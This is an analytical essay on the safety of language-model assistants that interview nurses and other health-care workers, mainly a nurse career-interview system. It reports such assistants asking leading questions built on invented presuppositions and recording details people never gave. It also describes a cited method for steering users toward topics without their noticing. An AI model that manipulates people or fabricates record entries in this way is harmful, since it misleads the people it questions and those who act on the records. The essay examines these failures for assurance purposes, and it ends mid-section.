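# Safety and assurance of language-model assistants that collect information from health-care workers

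## What these assistants do and how they can go wrong

Staff-information assistants are programs that use large language models to collect information from health-care workers and turn it into a written document. Some conduct a whole interview, while others read a draft and ask about whatever is missing. A third kind asks no questions and writes a note or fills in a form from a recorded conversation or spoken account. Nurses, care workers and physicians supply the information, and usually someone else reads the document and acts on it.

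That reader varies by task. In a career interview, a nurse talks about plans, training and worries, and the nurse's manager reads the report. Colleagues who look after the patient read nursing records and handovers (the account that one shift passes to the next). An incident report describes something that went wrong, such as a fall or a wrong dose, for the people responsible for safety in the hospital or care home. Clarifying questions ask a physician for a fact missing from a draft record. In US hospitals, documentation specialists send these questions, partly to make sure the bill is right. Cohen, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries*, studied whether a language model could take over this task.

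Lack of time is the usual reason for using these assistants. Hashimoto, Nakano and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Career Interview Dialogue System using Large Language Model-based Dynamic Slot Generation* that a nursing manager who first hears of a problem during the career interview has to deal with it on the spot. Their assistant questions the nurse beforehand and gives the manager a report to prepare from. They also hope nurses will answer more frankly, since earlier research found that people disclose more to a computer than to a human interviewer.

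### Slots and slot filling

The career-interview assistant is based on an idea from GUS, a program that Daniel Bobrow and colleagues at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center described in 1977. GUS acted as a travel agent for a client who wanted a simple return trip to one city in California. It worked from a frame, a kind of blank form whose lines are called slots. A slot is a named item of information that a dialogue system tries to fill, such as the destination, departure date or airline. Each slot has a type, such as "city" or "date", and a question that goes with it. In the original abstract, reproduced in Maas's Stanford lecture slides *Dialog system design* (2022), Bobrow and colleagues say they designed GUS for a "sympathetic and highly cooperative human". People booking flights generally fit that description, but a nurse who is thinking of resigning may not.

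Slot filling means reading a person's words and recording the values they give for the slots. *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the standard example, in which a traveller asks for morning flights from Boston to San Francisco on Tuesday. That one sentence fills four slots: origin, destination, day and time of day. The early commercial systems asked questions until every slot was full, then looked up the answer and reported it. Jurafsky and Martin write that this design dominated industry for more than thirty years and reached the general public around 2010 with phone assistants such as Apple's Siri.

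The same process applies in this invented career interview. Mori is a nurse who works day shifts on a surgical ward. The assistant has four slots to fill and first asks what she would like to do next year. She answers, "I'd like to stay on this ward, and I want to take the wound-care course." Her answer fills two slots. The assistant picks an empty one and asks whether anything about work worries her. "Not really," she replies. "My daughter starts school in April, so mornings will be tight." Finally, the assistant asks how she finds the job, and she says she likes her team.

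| Slot | After the first answer | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes for next year | stay on the surgical ward | stay on the surgical ward |
| Training preferences | wound-care course | wound-care course |
| Career-related concerns | empty | mornings tight from April, when daughter starts school |
| Job satisfaction | empty | likes her team |

The language model uses the last column to write in its report that Mori wants to stay on the surgical ward and take the wound-care course, that she likes her team, and that mornings will be difficult for her from April. Her manager now knows to bring up the April rota.

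The main change since GUS is how systems fill the slots. GUS used hand-written rules. Later systems used a trained model to tag each word of the sentence as belonging to a slot or to none, then copied out the tagged words. Such a tagger can put "Boston" in the wrong slot, but only if the traveller said "Boston". A large language model generates the value itself, so it can enter something the user never said. Hashimoto and colleagues instruct their model to keep to the user's own words, which is a sensible precaution but doesn't guarantee that it will. The loss of slot types also makes errors harder to detect. A program can reject "Tuesday" as the name of a city, but almost any sentence will pass as a "career-related concern".

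The traditional measure of this step is the slot error rate:

slot error rate = (inserted + deleted + substituted slots) ÷ (slots in the correct answer)

If the assistant had recorded that Mori wants to stay on the ward "with reduced hours", one of her four slots would hold a wrong value and the rate would be 1/4. In a sample of 66 user turns, Hashimoto and colleagues found that 85 of the 103 values their system filled in were correct. They do not separate the other 18 into inventions, misplacements and other errors, though the difference matters considerably to a manager reading the report.

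### From a fixed list to slots made on the spot

A fixed list suits flight booking because every traveller needs a destination and a date, but careers vary more. Hashimoto and colleagues name two weaknesses of using a fixed list in interviews. It misses anything that nobody thought to include, so a nurse whose real difficulty is a lack of promotion may never be asked about it. It also leads the system to ask everybody nearly the same things, so if the list has a slot for family problems, people who have none are still asked about them. A longer list misses fewer topics but leads to more irrelevant questions.

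Human interviewers deal with this by asking follow-up questions. *AInterviewer* (2026), which describes a platform for AI-led research interviews, says an interview guide can give examples of these questions, but the wording, and sometimes the question itself, has to come from what the person has just said. Slot generation lets a slot-filling system ask such questions too. The language model creates new slots from the conversation so far, and the assistant asks questions to fill them. After Mori's remark about her daughter, a useful new slot would be "preferred start time from April".

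Letting the model create slots during a conversation introduces a new source of error. Nursing managers at a university hospital chose the career-interview system's eight initial slots and could have removed a bad one before any nurse saw it, but nobody reviews the slots that the model creates. Hashimoto and colleagues report that their most significant limitation is that the model sometimes produces slots that do not fit the context or that rest on "non-existent information", but they do not report how often this happens.

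### Four failures

Suppose the assistant goes wrong just after Mori has mentioned her daughter. It can do so in four different ways.

A **hallucinated slot** rests on something the person never said and the record does not contain. For example, the model creates a slot called "strain from night shifts", and the assistant asks Mori, who works days, "With your daughter starting school, which part of the night shifts will be hardest to manage?"

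An **ill-fitting slot** does not suit the person or the purpose of the conversation. For example, the model creates the slot "daughter's after-school activities" for Mori. The slot assumes nothing false, because Mori has a daughter who is about to start school, but her manager has no use for the answer. Fixed lists also contain ill-fitting slots whenever an item is irrelevant to the person being asked.

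A **hallucinated value** is an answer that the assistant records in a slot, form or report although the person did not give it. For example, the report states that Mori wants reduced hours, which Mori did not say. This happened even though the slot "wishes for next year" is a proper one and the assistant asked the question well. An assistant that never asks questions can also produce hallucinated values.

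An **unnatural question** is one whose purpose is unclear to the person asked, or which changes the subject abruptly. For example, Mori says that mornings will be tight, and the assistant replies, "Which month would suit you for the wound-care course?" The assistant has good reason to collect this information, because she asked for the course herself and her manager will have to schedule it. But the question ignores the worry she has just raised.

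In these examples, the question about night shifts sounds the most natural because it follows up on her last remark, even though it has no basis. The question about the course sounds out of place despite having a good basis. Real systems also show this gap between sounding natural and having a basis. Hashimoto (2025) observes that nurses who are considering leaving rarely answer honestly when asked "Do you want to quit?" at the outset, although no question could be more relevant to them. Hashimoto and colleagues also tested three versions of their assistant with a user simulator, a language model that plays the person being interviewed so that developers can test a system without people. The version that drew the most inferences about the nurse also received the highest ratings for naturalness. Good ratings for naturalness are therefore weak evidence that the slots are well grounded.

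Each failure also needs its own check. To find a hallucinated slot, a reviewer has to compare it with the transcript and the staff record. Comparing the report with the transcript reveals a hallucinated value. Someone who knows what the interview is for, usually the manager, should judge whether a slot fits, and the person who answered a question can best judge whether it was unnatural.

Hashimoto and colleagues' career-interview system depends on its model guessing at unspoken reasons, which is a borderline case of hallucination. In their example, a nurse expresses interest in management, and the model infers that the nurse may want fewer night shifts and creates the slot "dissatisfaction with night shifts". If neither the nurse nor the record has mentioned such dissatisfaction, the slot is hallucinated under the definition above, even if the guess is right. The wording of the question then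 matters, because "How do you find the night shifts?" leaves the nurse free to say that they are fine, while "What bothers you most about the night shifts?" assumes that something does.

### From failure to harm

The mildest harm is wasted time, which comes mainly from ill-fitting slots. *Dynamic Surveys* (2026), on questionnaires that a language model adapts to each respondent, warns that personalised follow-up questions lengthen a survey and can overwhelm people, which makes the data worse; shorter or repetitive answers are an early sign. Superfluous questions can also damage the document itself. Cohen and colleagues examined 21,309 question-and-answer turns about real visits, with a simulated clinician giving the answers, and in 9% of them the resulting update made the note or the billing codes worse. The most common fault in those questions was asking for something already settled, after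 which the model rewrote the text anyway and introduced errors.

Distress is harder to document. Career interviews often concern resignation or transfer, which Hashimoto and colleagues describe as a psychological burden for both sides. If Mori, who wants to stay, is asked why she is leaving, she may well wonder what her manager has said about her. A hallucinated slot can cause this distress even when the assistant phrases the question gently, and so can an abrupt question based on a correct slot.

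A leading question can distort the answer. *SparkMe* (2026), which presents an AI interviewer for qualitative research, defines a leading question as one that steers the response by introducing new content, embedding a presupposition or implicitly evaluating an answer. The night-shift question embeds a presupposition. Mori might correct it, but if she is tired or assumes that the assistant knows something about next year's rota, she might instead say that the early part of the night would be hardest. The assistant would record her answer faithfully, so the report would match the transcript, and the manager would read that Mori is worried about night shifts.

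People do accept false presuppositions of this kind. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 participants a silent video of a robbery, then asked most of them 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One asked about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", though the robbers had come on foot. Participants who were not asked the questions later reported false memories on 10.8% of the five misleading points. The figure was 21.6% for those who answered a written survey, 26.8% for those questioned by a scripted chatbot, and 36.4% for those questioned by a language model. A week later, it was 36.8% for the language-model group.

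The last two figures overstate the danger for interview assistants, because the researchers had told the language model to agree with each answer and elaborate on it. The survey result is more relevant here, because the wording of the questions was enough to double the false memories. It is uncertain how far this applies to nurses. Mori knows whether she works nights far better than someone remembers a video, but she may be much less sure why she feels tired, and career interviews are meant to collect reasons and feelings. Leading wording is also avoidable. In an automated audit of two AI interviewers, *SparkMe* reports only five questions in the lowest category.

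US hospitals already have a rule against asking clinicians leading questions. It appears in *Guidelines for Achieving a Compliant Query Practice* (2026), published by AHIMA and ACDIS, two professional associations for health records and clinical documentation. Each question must also cite the evidence in the record that prompted it. A question may report a heart rate of 120, but it may call this tachycardia (an abnormally fast heartbeat) only if a clinician already has. The same rule applies to questions written by language models, which the associations warn can be leading. In effect, it forbids an assistant from basing a question on information it has made up. There appears to be no similar rule for career interviews.

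Hallucinated values can cause harm most directly because they go straight into the document. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Of the 565 notes, 31.3% contained at least one verified failure. That count includes both omissions and inventions and depends heavily on how strict the reviewers are, but individual cases are clear. When a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer about allergies, the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a suspected heart attack. In another note, where the patient's name was inaudible, the scribe entered "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. Fox and colleagues describe the common pattern as filling unknowns with invented specifics instead of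 flagging them.

One remedy is review by the person who gave the information. In the career-interview system, the nurse reads the report and chooses what the manager will see. Mori would probably strike out "reduced hours", but she is less likely to strike out a remark about night shifts that she remembers making. A safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use) therefore cannot rely on review alone.

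A wrong entry may also spread further in a patient's record than in a manager's report. AI systems increasingly both write and read health records. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) examines what happens when one system enters a possible diagnosis that the evidence does not support and that a clinician would have left out. The next system may treat the entry as a sign that clinicians are considering the disease.

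## How a nurse career-interview system creates its own questions

Mori's invented interview is a simplified version of a real one. Hashimoto and colleagues built their Japanese-language career-interview system on the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o and presented it in January 2025 at COLING, a computational linguistics conference. The program calls the language model several times in every turn, each time with a different prompt (the written instructions sent to the model with the conversation), though the nurse seems to be talking to a single interviewer.

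### From questionnaire to report

Before the conversation, the nurse fills in a short self-assessment questionnaire. The university hospital where one of the researchers works already had such a form, and its nursing managers base their interviews on it. On the form, the nurse states which career direction she would like (for example, management, generalist nursing, teaching or a specialised area), what training she wants, and whether she would like to continue, transfer, resign or study further next year.

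The conversation opens with small talk, such as "Have you been busy lately?" Once a career topic comes up, the program moves to the interview phase. It starts with the eight slots that the managers regard as the minimum for a career interview:

- career aspirations for next year
- career development plan
- future department preferences
- career-related concerns
- training preferences
- current job duties
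- job satisfaction
- job dissatisfaction

Three of these slots overlap with the questionnaire, so the model may be able to fill them before the first question. Each slot also has a category, such as "Career, Concerns", which helps organise the report.

In each turn of the interview phase, the model starts with slot filling, in which it reads the conversation and the current slots, then returns the whole list with any new values added. It then moves to slot generation, in which it may add up to five empty slots. Finally, it chooses an empty slot and writes one question of at most 100 characters, sometimes covering two related slots. It writes in the voice of Keiko Naasu, a fictional 34-year-old nurse with more than ten years' experience, who speaks casually to the user as a junior colleague.

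The interview ends when more than 80% of the slots have values or after a set number of turns, which Hashimoto and colleagues do not specify. The model then writes a report from the slots and the conversation. Finally, the nurse selects what to share, and the researchers base much of their argument for privacy on this step.

### Three versions of the interviewer

Hashimoto and colleagues compared three versions of the system. The fixed-slot version covers only the managers' eight slots. The generation version also creates new slots from the conversation. In the abduction version, the model first looks for something surprising in what the nurse has said and guesses at an explanation, then creates slots to explore that guess.

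To show the difference, the researchers gave all three versions the same conversation and last remark. The fixed-slot version asked about "future department preferences", the next slot on its list. The generation version created the slots "interest in other occupations" and "occupations of interest", and asked about the first. The abduction version created three slots and asked about "dissatisfaction with nursing career", which contains a complaint, while the generation version's slots are neutral headings.

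Early in development, the slots the system generated strayed off topic, and some were unsuitable for a career interview. Hashimoto and colleagues tried to constrain them with abduction. They found a possible rule in the work of Katsuya Takanashi, who had observed that supervisors in dietary assessments use abductive questioning when a patrol member reports a serious potential risk. They hoped the same reasoning would uncover serious risks in a nurse's career, above all an unspoken wish to resign. In their simulated test, the version with abduction collected the most information.

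### Abduction gives a reason to suspect

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce coined the term "abduction" for forming explanatory hypotheses. Hashimoto and colleagues apply his schema, which has two premises and a conclusion, to their example of a nurse who is already considering resigning because she dislikes night shifts.

| Step | Peirce's schema | Night-shift example |
|---|---|---|
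| First premise | Someone observes a surprising fact, C. | The nurse says she is interested in management positions. |
| Second premise | If A were true, C would be a matter of course. | If she wanted a management position with fewer night shifts, her interest would be natural. |
| Conclusion | There is reason to suspect A. | There is reason to suspect that she wants a management position with fewer night shifts. |
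| Slot generation, outside the schema | | The model creates the slot "dissatisfaction with night shifts". |

The first premise must be a surprising fact, which Hashimoto and colleagues define in the prompt as one that greatly exceeds normal expectations, such as an intention to resign. An interest in nursing management hardly meets that definition, because management is the first career option on the hospital's own questionnaire.

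The second premise is true only because A already contains C, since anyone who wants a management position with fewer night shifts wants a management position. The part about night shifts adds nothing to the explanation, and higher pay or a wish to improve the ward would explain her interest just as well. The slot then goes beyond the conclusion, since a nurse may want fewer nights for her children's sake without having any complaint about the nights themselves.

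The guess is correct in this example because the researchers specified at the start that the nurse was unhappy with night shifts. Mori, who works days, could express the same interest in management and get the same slot.

How often such a guess is right depends on how many nurses would say the same thing for other reasons, which the schema leaves out. Suppose that 10 nurses in 100 want a management position to get away from night shifts, and that all 10 mention management. Suppose also that 30 of the other 90 mention it for different reasons. With these invented figures:

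share of correct guesses = 10 ÷ (10 + 30) = 25%

The second premise is true of all ten nurses, but the guess is wrong three times out of four. The guess may still be worth asking about if the risk is serious and the wording makes it easy for the nurse to say no.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*, Peirce gave abduction the modest role of coming up with theories. People test a theory later, by working out what else would follow from it and checking whether it does. In 1958, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected that the schema cannot be the source of a new idea, because A already appears in the second premise. He considered reading abduction instead as a filter that picks out hypotheses worth investigating without accepting them as true, but rejected this because endless hypotheses could account for the same fact. The encyclopedia's reply is that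 far fewer would explain it satisfactorily.

The filter reading fits the career-interview system fairly well. The idea about night shifts comes from what the model has learned about nursing, and the schema serves only to select it as worth a question. Frankfurt's objection also applies, because the prompt doesn't require A to explain C better than rival hypotheses do.

*Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models generally did worse on abductive tasks than on deductive ones. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey, finds that training rarely targets the quality of a model's explanations or its uncertainty about them. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o, but their guesses about a nurse's motives still need checking. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) leaves this checking to people. The model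 suggests hypotheses that a person might have missed, often mixed with irrelevant ones, and the person evaluates them. The career-interview system turns its hypotheses into questions without anyone evaluating them first.

### How a guess becomes a question

The abduction version first writes the surprising fact and the suspected reason in separate fields, which clearly marks the reason as a guess. This marking is lost when the program adds the new slots to the list, because each slot has only a name, a category and an empty value, with no field for the suspected reason or the remark that prompted it. The prompt calls for a "detailed description" of every slot, but the output format has no field for one.

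The next call to the model, which writes the question, includes the conversation and the slot list but not the hypothesis. "Dissatisfaction with night shifts", which the model guessed, therefore looks the same as "job dissatisfaction", which the managers chose to raise with everyone. At this step, the model can turn a guess into a question that presupposes it. The instructions for writing questions don't warn against leading ones, and telling the model to avoid abstract questions could make leading ones more likely, since "What bothers you most about the night shifts?" is more concrete than "How do you find your working hours?"

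One of the conversations that Hashimoto and colleagues publish contains a mild example. Aoi Endo, a simulated nurse, tells the abduction version that she coordinates her team, trains new staff and creates care plans. The assistant then asks, "Regarding leadership skills, what specific skills do you want to improve?" She has not said that she wants to improve any. She answers that she would like to strengthen her communication skills, although her persona does not mention this wish. The assumption may have come from her questionnaire, which the researchers do not print. It is fairly harmless, but a false assumption about night shifts could enter the report in the same way.

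If a nurse replies that her night shifts are fine, that is good evidence against the hypothesis that she is dissatisfied with them, but the system has no proper way to use it. The slot-filling prompt forbids deleting slots, so "dissatisfaction with night shifts" stays on the list. The slot may receive a value such as "none". If it stays empty instead, the model can ask about it again in different words. The program keeps a history of its abductions only to stop the model from repeating them.

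Most of the bans in the slot-generation prompts concern repetition and format. The generation version prohibits slots identical to existing ones. In the abduction version, Hashimoto and colleagues extend the ban to similar slots and repeated abductions, unless the inferred matter is different. Both prompts instruct the model to draw on the conversation and the questionnaire, but neither prohibits slots that lack support in these sources or requires the model to identify the remark behind a slot. The abduction prompt also explicitly allows "inferred information".

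Two further details of the prompts weaken the grounding. Hashimoto and colleagues say the prompts include the questionnaire, but the printed prompts have places only for the conversation, the slots and the abduction history. If the model does not see the questionnaire, it cannot check a guess against it. The prompts also allow slots unrelated to the nurse's career. That makes sense for childcare, which can affect a rota, but it also allows ill-fitting slots such as "daughter's after-school activities".

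One line of the abduction prompt would help if the model followed it. Where there is a suspected reason A, the model must create the slot from C, which is what the nurse actually said. This conflicts with the researchers' description of slots that explore A, and the line may be a mistake in the original or in the translation from Japanese. The night-shift slot and "dissatisfaction with nursing career" both seem to come from A.

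### How fast the list grows

Both slot-generation prompts require new slots to be empty, with the value always set to "null" (no value). The published conversations include what each side said but not the slot lists, so readers cannot use them to check whether the model followed this instruction. The model can still fill a new slot without a separate question, because it rereads the whole conversation in the next turn and may find the answer in an earlier remark.

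The generation version created an average of 2.38 slots for each thing the user said, and the abduction version created 3.78. If all of these stay on the list, the total after *t* turns is 8 + 2.38*t* or 8 + 3.78*t*. The simulated conversations lasted 6 to 15 turns and averaged 9.2, including small talk.

| Turns with slot generation | Generation version: slots on the list | Values needed to pass 80% | Abduction version: slots on the list | Values needed to pass 80% |
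|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 16 | 27 | 22 |
| 10 | 32 | 26 | 46 | 37 |
| 15 | 44 | 35 | 65 | 52 |

The slot-filling sample gives an idea of how fast the values come in: 103 values in 66 turns, or about 1.56 per turn. The 80% rule ends the conversation when

*k* + *ft* > 0.8(8 + *gt*)

where *k* is the number of slots with values at the start, *f* is the number filled per turn and *g* is the number created per turn. Rearranging gives

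(*f* − 0.8*g*)*t* > 6.4 − *k*

If six or fewer slots have values at the start, the right-hand side is positive. If *f* is also below 0.8*g*, the left-hand side is negative and the rule can never end the conversation. To avoid this, the generation version would have to fill more than 1.90 slots per turn and the abduction version more than 3.02, so both fall short at 1.56 slots per turn. Even if the questionnaire supplies three values at the start, the generation version has filled about 59% of its slots after ten turns, and the abduction version about 41%. The fixed-slot version needs seven values, which takes about five turns if no slots are filled at the start.

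These are averages, and the filling rate is only approximate. Hashimoto and colleagues took the 66 turns from the generated conversations without separating the three versions. The abduction version has more empty slots and may fill them faster, but it would have to fill them almost twice as fast to reach 80%. Some of the 103 values may also have updated slots that were already filled, which would make the true rate lower. The generation version is closer to the threshold, and the number of slots it creates varies widely from turn to turn, so some of its conversations may well reach 80%. Conversations in the abduction version almost certainly end at the turn limit.

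The published conversations fit this reasoning only loosely. Endo's ended after seven answers with the fixed-slot version and after eleven with each of the other versions. Those of another simulated nurse, Aoi Takahashi, all ended after ten. Hashimoto and colleagues do not report which rule ended the conversations.

The 80% rule was the only part of the design that tied the end of the interview to what the assistant had learned. Because the rule never applies, the turn limit ends the conversation regardless of what has been covered. Hashimoto describes the method as grounded in a predefined initial slot set, yet after ten turns the managers' eight slots make up only about 17% of the abduction version's list. The assistant adds nearly four slots per turn but asks only one question, so it can never ask about most of them. The question-writing prompt has no instruction to put the managers' slots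 first. In Endo's conversation with the abduction version, the last six questions follow a single thread from her preparations for management to the training of new staff, and none asks about job dissatisfaction.

An easy fix would be to apply the 80% rule only to the managers' eight slots and set a separate limit on generated slots. *SparkMe* (Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang, 2026) takes a more elaborate approach, weighing coverage of a fixed topic guide against discovering new themes and the cost of the interview.

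### What goes wrong, according to the researchers

Hashimoto and colleagues attribute bad slots to "excessive inference or misinterpretation" by the model. They treat ill-fitting slots and slots based on non-existent information as one problem, and warn that the question-writing step turns both into unnatural or ineffective questions.

They measure slot generation directly only by counting the slots created, and they conclude from this count that this part of the system meets "a certain standard". A model that invented slots freely would also do well on this measure. They explain that the quality of a slot is difficult to determine. It is difficult to judge whether a slot suits the purpose of the interview, but much easier to check whether it has any basis in the conversation. The 16 conversations with the abduction version probably produced around 500 slots, and two people could compare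 that many with the transcripts in a few days.

The researchers also warn that too many slots can make the assistant's speech less natural and its replies inconsistent, because every call to the model includes the slot list and the prompt can grow too long. Repeated copying may be a bigger problem than length. Even 46 slots amount to only a few pages of text, which GPT-4o can read easily, but the model has to write out the entire list each time it fills slots and is allowed to update old values. A correct value from the second turn therefore has many chances to change before the report.

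### Would the proposed remedies work?

Hashimoto and colleagues propose filtering out less relevant slots, mainly to shorten the prompt. This should help with ill-fitting slots but would do little about hallucinated ones, because "strain from night shifts" is highly relevant to a nurse's career even when the nurse works days. To catch that slot, the filter would have to check whether anything the nurse said supports it. The model could attach the nurse's own words to each new slot, and the program could reject any slot whose quotation does not appear in the conversation or the questionnaire.

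The interviewer in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) works under a similar restriction. It asks ten core questions, one for each of ten fixed psychological domains, and then only three to five follow-up questions that quote the participant's own words. A quotation would show Mori which remark a question came from, but it would not prevent a bad inference. The model could quote her interest in management and still ask about night shifts.

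Systems with even less freedom seem to avoid the problem. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025) reviewed three studies of AI voice interviewers for surveys, and none reported an invented question, though some may have gone unreported. Keeping to a script also gives up the flexibility that slot generation is meant to provide.

Relevance filters can skew the information an interview system collects. *Tree-Based Interview Topic Guidance for Collecting Target Information under Adaptive Topic continuation/switching* (Nagasawa, Hashimoto and Shiramatsu, 2026) tests a system that generates several candidate questions and selects the one closest in meaning to the current topic and the information it is meant to collect. The researchers ran 100 simulated interviews in each of four conditions, with 24 target questions ranging from hobbies to negative aspects of the person's character. Combining this selection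 with extra questions designed to lead towards the targets raised the share of target information collected from 10.8% to 26.6%, but most of that information concerned hobbies and past difficulties. The researchers think the similarity measure responds more to how personal a question is than to its topic. A filter of this kind in the career interview could discard the questions about resignation that abduction is supposed to produce.

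Hashimoto and colleagues also propose letting the user stop the conversation when the assistant responds inappropriately, to reduce the psychological burden. Nurses should have this option, but it is a weak safeguard against bad slots. It works only if the nurse notices the problem and is prepared to break off an interview that her manager expects her to complete, and she then loses the chance to mention anything else. A button marked "this doesn't apply to me" would be easier to use and would let her continue the interview. The program would then have to delete the slot, which the current slot-filling prompt does not allow.

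The most promising remedy is to show the nurse the reasoning behind a question. The researchers suggest this for questions whose purpose is unclear, but it would also help with hidden presuppositions. The assistant might say, "You mentioned management. Some people like it because there are fewer nights. Is that part of it for you?" The nurse can see that this is a guess and can easily reject it. To do this, the program would have to pass the hypothesis to the step that writes the question.

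An explanation can still be leading, because it introduces an idea that the nurse did not raise. It may also alarm her if it reveals a hypothesis that she wants to resign. These are good reasons to word explanations carefully and to leave some hypotheses unexplored.

*Analyzing Utterance Selection for Unnoticeable Topic Induction in Target-Guided Conversation Systems* (Yoshida and Yoshino, 2026) describes a way to select utterances that move a conversation towards a target topic without the user noticing the intention. The method made the steering less noticeable. It would probably make a career interview seem smoother, but it would also make it harder for nurses to recognise a question that rests on a wrong guess.

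The group's later work confirms that unclear purpose is a problem. In the Japanese-language *論点予測に基づく動的仮説スロット生成を用いた対話フレームワークの検討*, Hashimoto, Nagasawa and Shiramatsu (2026) report that when nurses role-played interviews, the fixed-slot version did best at making its intentions clear and avoiding abrupt changes of topic. With the version that formed hypotheses, it was sometimes hard to tell why the assistant was asking a question at that moment. To address this, they predict what the next question should explore (future decisions, feelings or the cause of a problem) and restrict the model's guesses to that.

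The prediction is still rough. In place of a purpose-built predictor, the researchers trained a model on emotional-support conversations to predict which of eight strategies the counsellor would use next. It was right 29.8% of the time, about as often as the earlier systems they cite (28.57% and 31.2%). A prediction that differs from the counsellor's choice can still lead to a good question, but such a predictor is hard to rely on to keep an interview on course.

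The new prompts also treat guesses inconsistently. When the focus is the cause of a problem, the model must start from facts in what the user has said. When the focus is feelings, it must record what the user feels, or seems likely to feel, as fact and build further guesses on that, so the abduction may start from a guess. Hashimoto, Nagasawa and Shiramatsu argue that a hypothesis need not be entirely correct, because its purpose is to get the user talking. This is reasonable as long as the assistant leaves the hypothesis open. In their example, a student describes poor grades and feeling stupid, and the model creates the slot "loss of confidence". The assistant then asks whether the poor grades are making the student lose confidence, and the student can answer no.

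## Information yield and naturalness in the test with simulated nurses

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the fixed-slot, generation and abduction versions on simulated nurses because they thought that putting real nurses through so many conditions would be too great a psychological burden. They wanted to know how natural each version's conversation would seem and how much of the information needed by a manager it would obtain. The same version of GPT-4o played both the interviewer and the nurse. Current models are far more capable, so the scores are more useful for comparing the three designs than for judging what such an assistant can do today.

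### How the test worked

The researchers wrote 16 personas, which nursing managers reviewed. Each persona came with a completed self-assessment questionnaire and a few check items, the facts that a good preliminary interview should bring out. Aoi Endo has three: she wants to move into nursing management, is dissatisfied with her chances of promotion, and wants to stay at the same hospital. Aoi Takahashi, an orthopaedic nurse whose son is about to start school, has two: she wants to become a generalist and worries about balancing work and family. The personas have 50 check items in total, an average of 3.1 each.

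Every persona talked to every version once, which produced 48 conversations. The researchers counted an item as collected if it came up anywhere in the conversation. The information yield is the number of items collected divided by 50.

The simulator's instructions made it easy to interview. It had to treat the assistant as a reliable senior nurse and answer from its persona even when a question had nothing to do with that persona. A badly chosen question could therefore still elicit a wanted item of information. In Endo's conversation with the fixed-slot version, for example, the assistant asks what support would make her busy job easier, and she replies that she is dissatisfied with the lack of promotion opportunities. A real nurse might not mention promotion without a more relevant question.

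### What each version collected

| Version | Items per persona (of 3.1) | All personas (of 50) | Personas concerned with resignation or transfer (of 27) | Other personas (of 23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed slots | 2.3 | 37 | 18 | 19 |
| Generation | 2.0 | 32 | 18 | 14 |
| Abduction | 2.8 | 44 or 45 | 23 | 21 or 22 |

Hashimoto and colleagues report the averages and the figures for resignation and transfer. The other two columns follow from these and from their remark that the generation version collected five fewer items than the fixed-slot version. The yields come to 74%, 64% and just under 90%.

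The researchers report no significance test for yield, but the totals limit what such a test could show. A sign test counts only the items that one version collected and the other missed. If the two versions were equally good, each of these items would be equally likely to favour either one. The generation version collected five fewer items than the fixed-slot version, so the most lopsided split possible is five to nil. A split that lopsided, in either direction, would happen by chance one time in 16 (*p* = 0.0625), which is above the usual 5% threshold. The same is true of the abduction version's lead of 23 to 18 on resignation and transfer, the result that matters most to the researchers' argument.

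Over all 50 items, the abduction version's lead over the fixed-slot version could have a *p*-value from 0.008 to 0.17, depending on how the items split. Only its lead over the generation version is significant for every possible split (*p* of about 0.02 at most). Even that *p*-value is a little too low, because items from the same conversation are not independent.

The comparison may also favour the versions that asked more questions. Hashimoto and colleagues say that a good preliminary interview gets more information from a limited number of turns, but they do not report how many turns each version took. If Endo's interviews were typical, with seven answers for the fixed-slot version and eleven for each of the others, some of the abduction version's lead over the fixed-slot version comes from its longer interviews.

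In the published conversations, which cover only Endo and Takahashi, the abduction version does not collect the most information. On a plain reading, it collects three of their five items, the generation version four, and the fixed-slot version two or three, depending on whether Endo's request for management training counts as an ambition to manage. Two personas out of 16 are too few to contradict the averages, but they show how much a single conversation can vary.

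The simulator caused some of this variation. In the generation version's interview, Endo says that she is also considering other hospitals, although her persona specifies that she wants to stay where she is. If she had been real, an accurate report of the interview would have told her manager that she might leave. Raters gave the simulated nurses 5.04 out of 7 for keeping to their personas and 5.13 for sounding natural, which the researchers considered good enough.

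### Why new slots alone did not help

Hashimoto and colleagues had expected slot generation to collect more information than a fixed list, and they attributed its poor result to the narrow range of topics it covered. When the conversation reached a possible concern, the model kept asking about it, and it often got stuck on current job duties. The prompt included no instructions on when to move on.

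The results by persona fit this explanation. The generation version did as well as the fixed list with nurses who were thinking of leaving or transferring, and fell short only with the others. Persistence probably helps with a nurse who has one pressing problem, but a fairly content nurse may have several smaller, unrelated wishes, which are easy to reach with a list of eight headings.

The number of slots cannot be the reason, because the abduction version created more of them and collected the most. The researchers credit abduction itself, because the model guessed at a reason and asked about it whenever a nurse hinted at leaving. That could explain why this version collected five more items than either of the others from nurses concerned with leaving, but not why it also collected seven or eight more than the generation version from the other nurses, where there was less to guess at.

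Another possible explanation is a difference between the prompts. The abduction prompt has a wider ban on similar slots than the generation prompt, and only the abduction prompt includes the instruction to "ensure diversity in categories when creating slots". These instructions directly discourage narrowness and do not involve abduction. The experiment cannot separate their effect from that of abduction, but testing a fourth version with the diversity instructions and without abduction could. If that version collected as much information, a hospital could get the breadth without having an assistant guess at its nurses' motives.

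A fixed list does not guarantee breadth either. In Takahashi's interview with the fixed-slot version, every answer after her opening remark about work concerns her son's care or the shifts she would need for it, and her wish to become a generalist never comes up. The model that writes the questions receives the conversation as well as the slots, so it can keep asking about one topic and leave most of the managers' headings empty.

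### Naturalness as effort and effect

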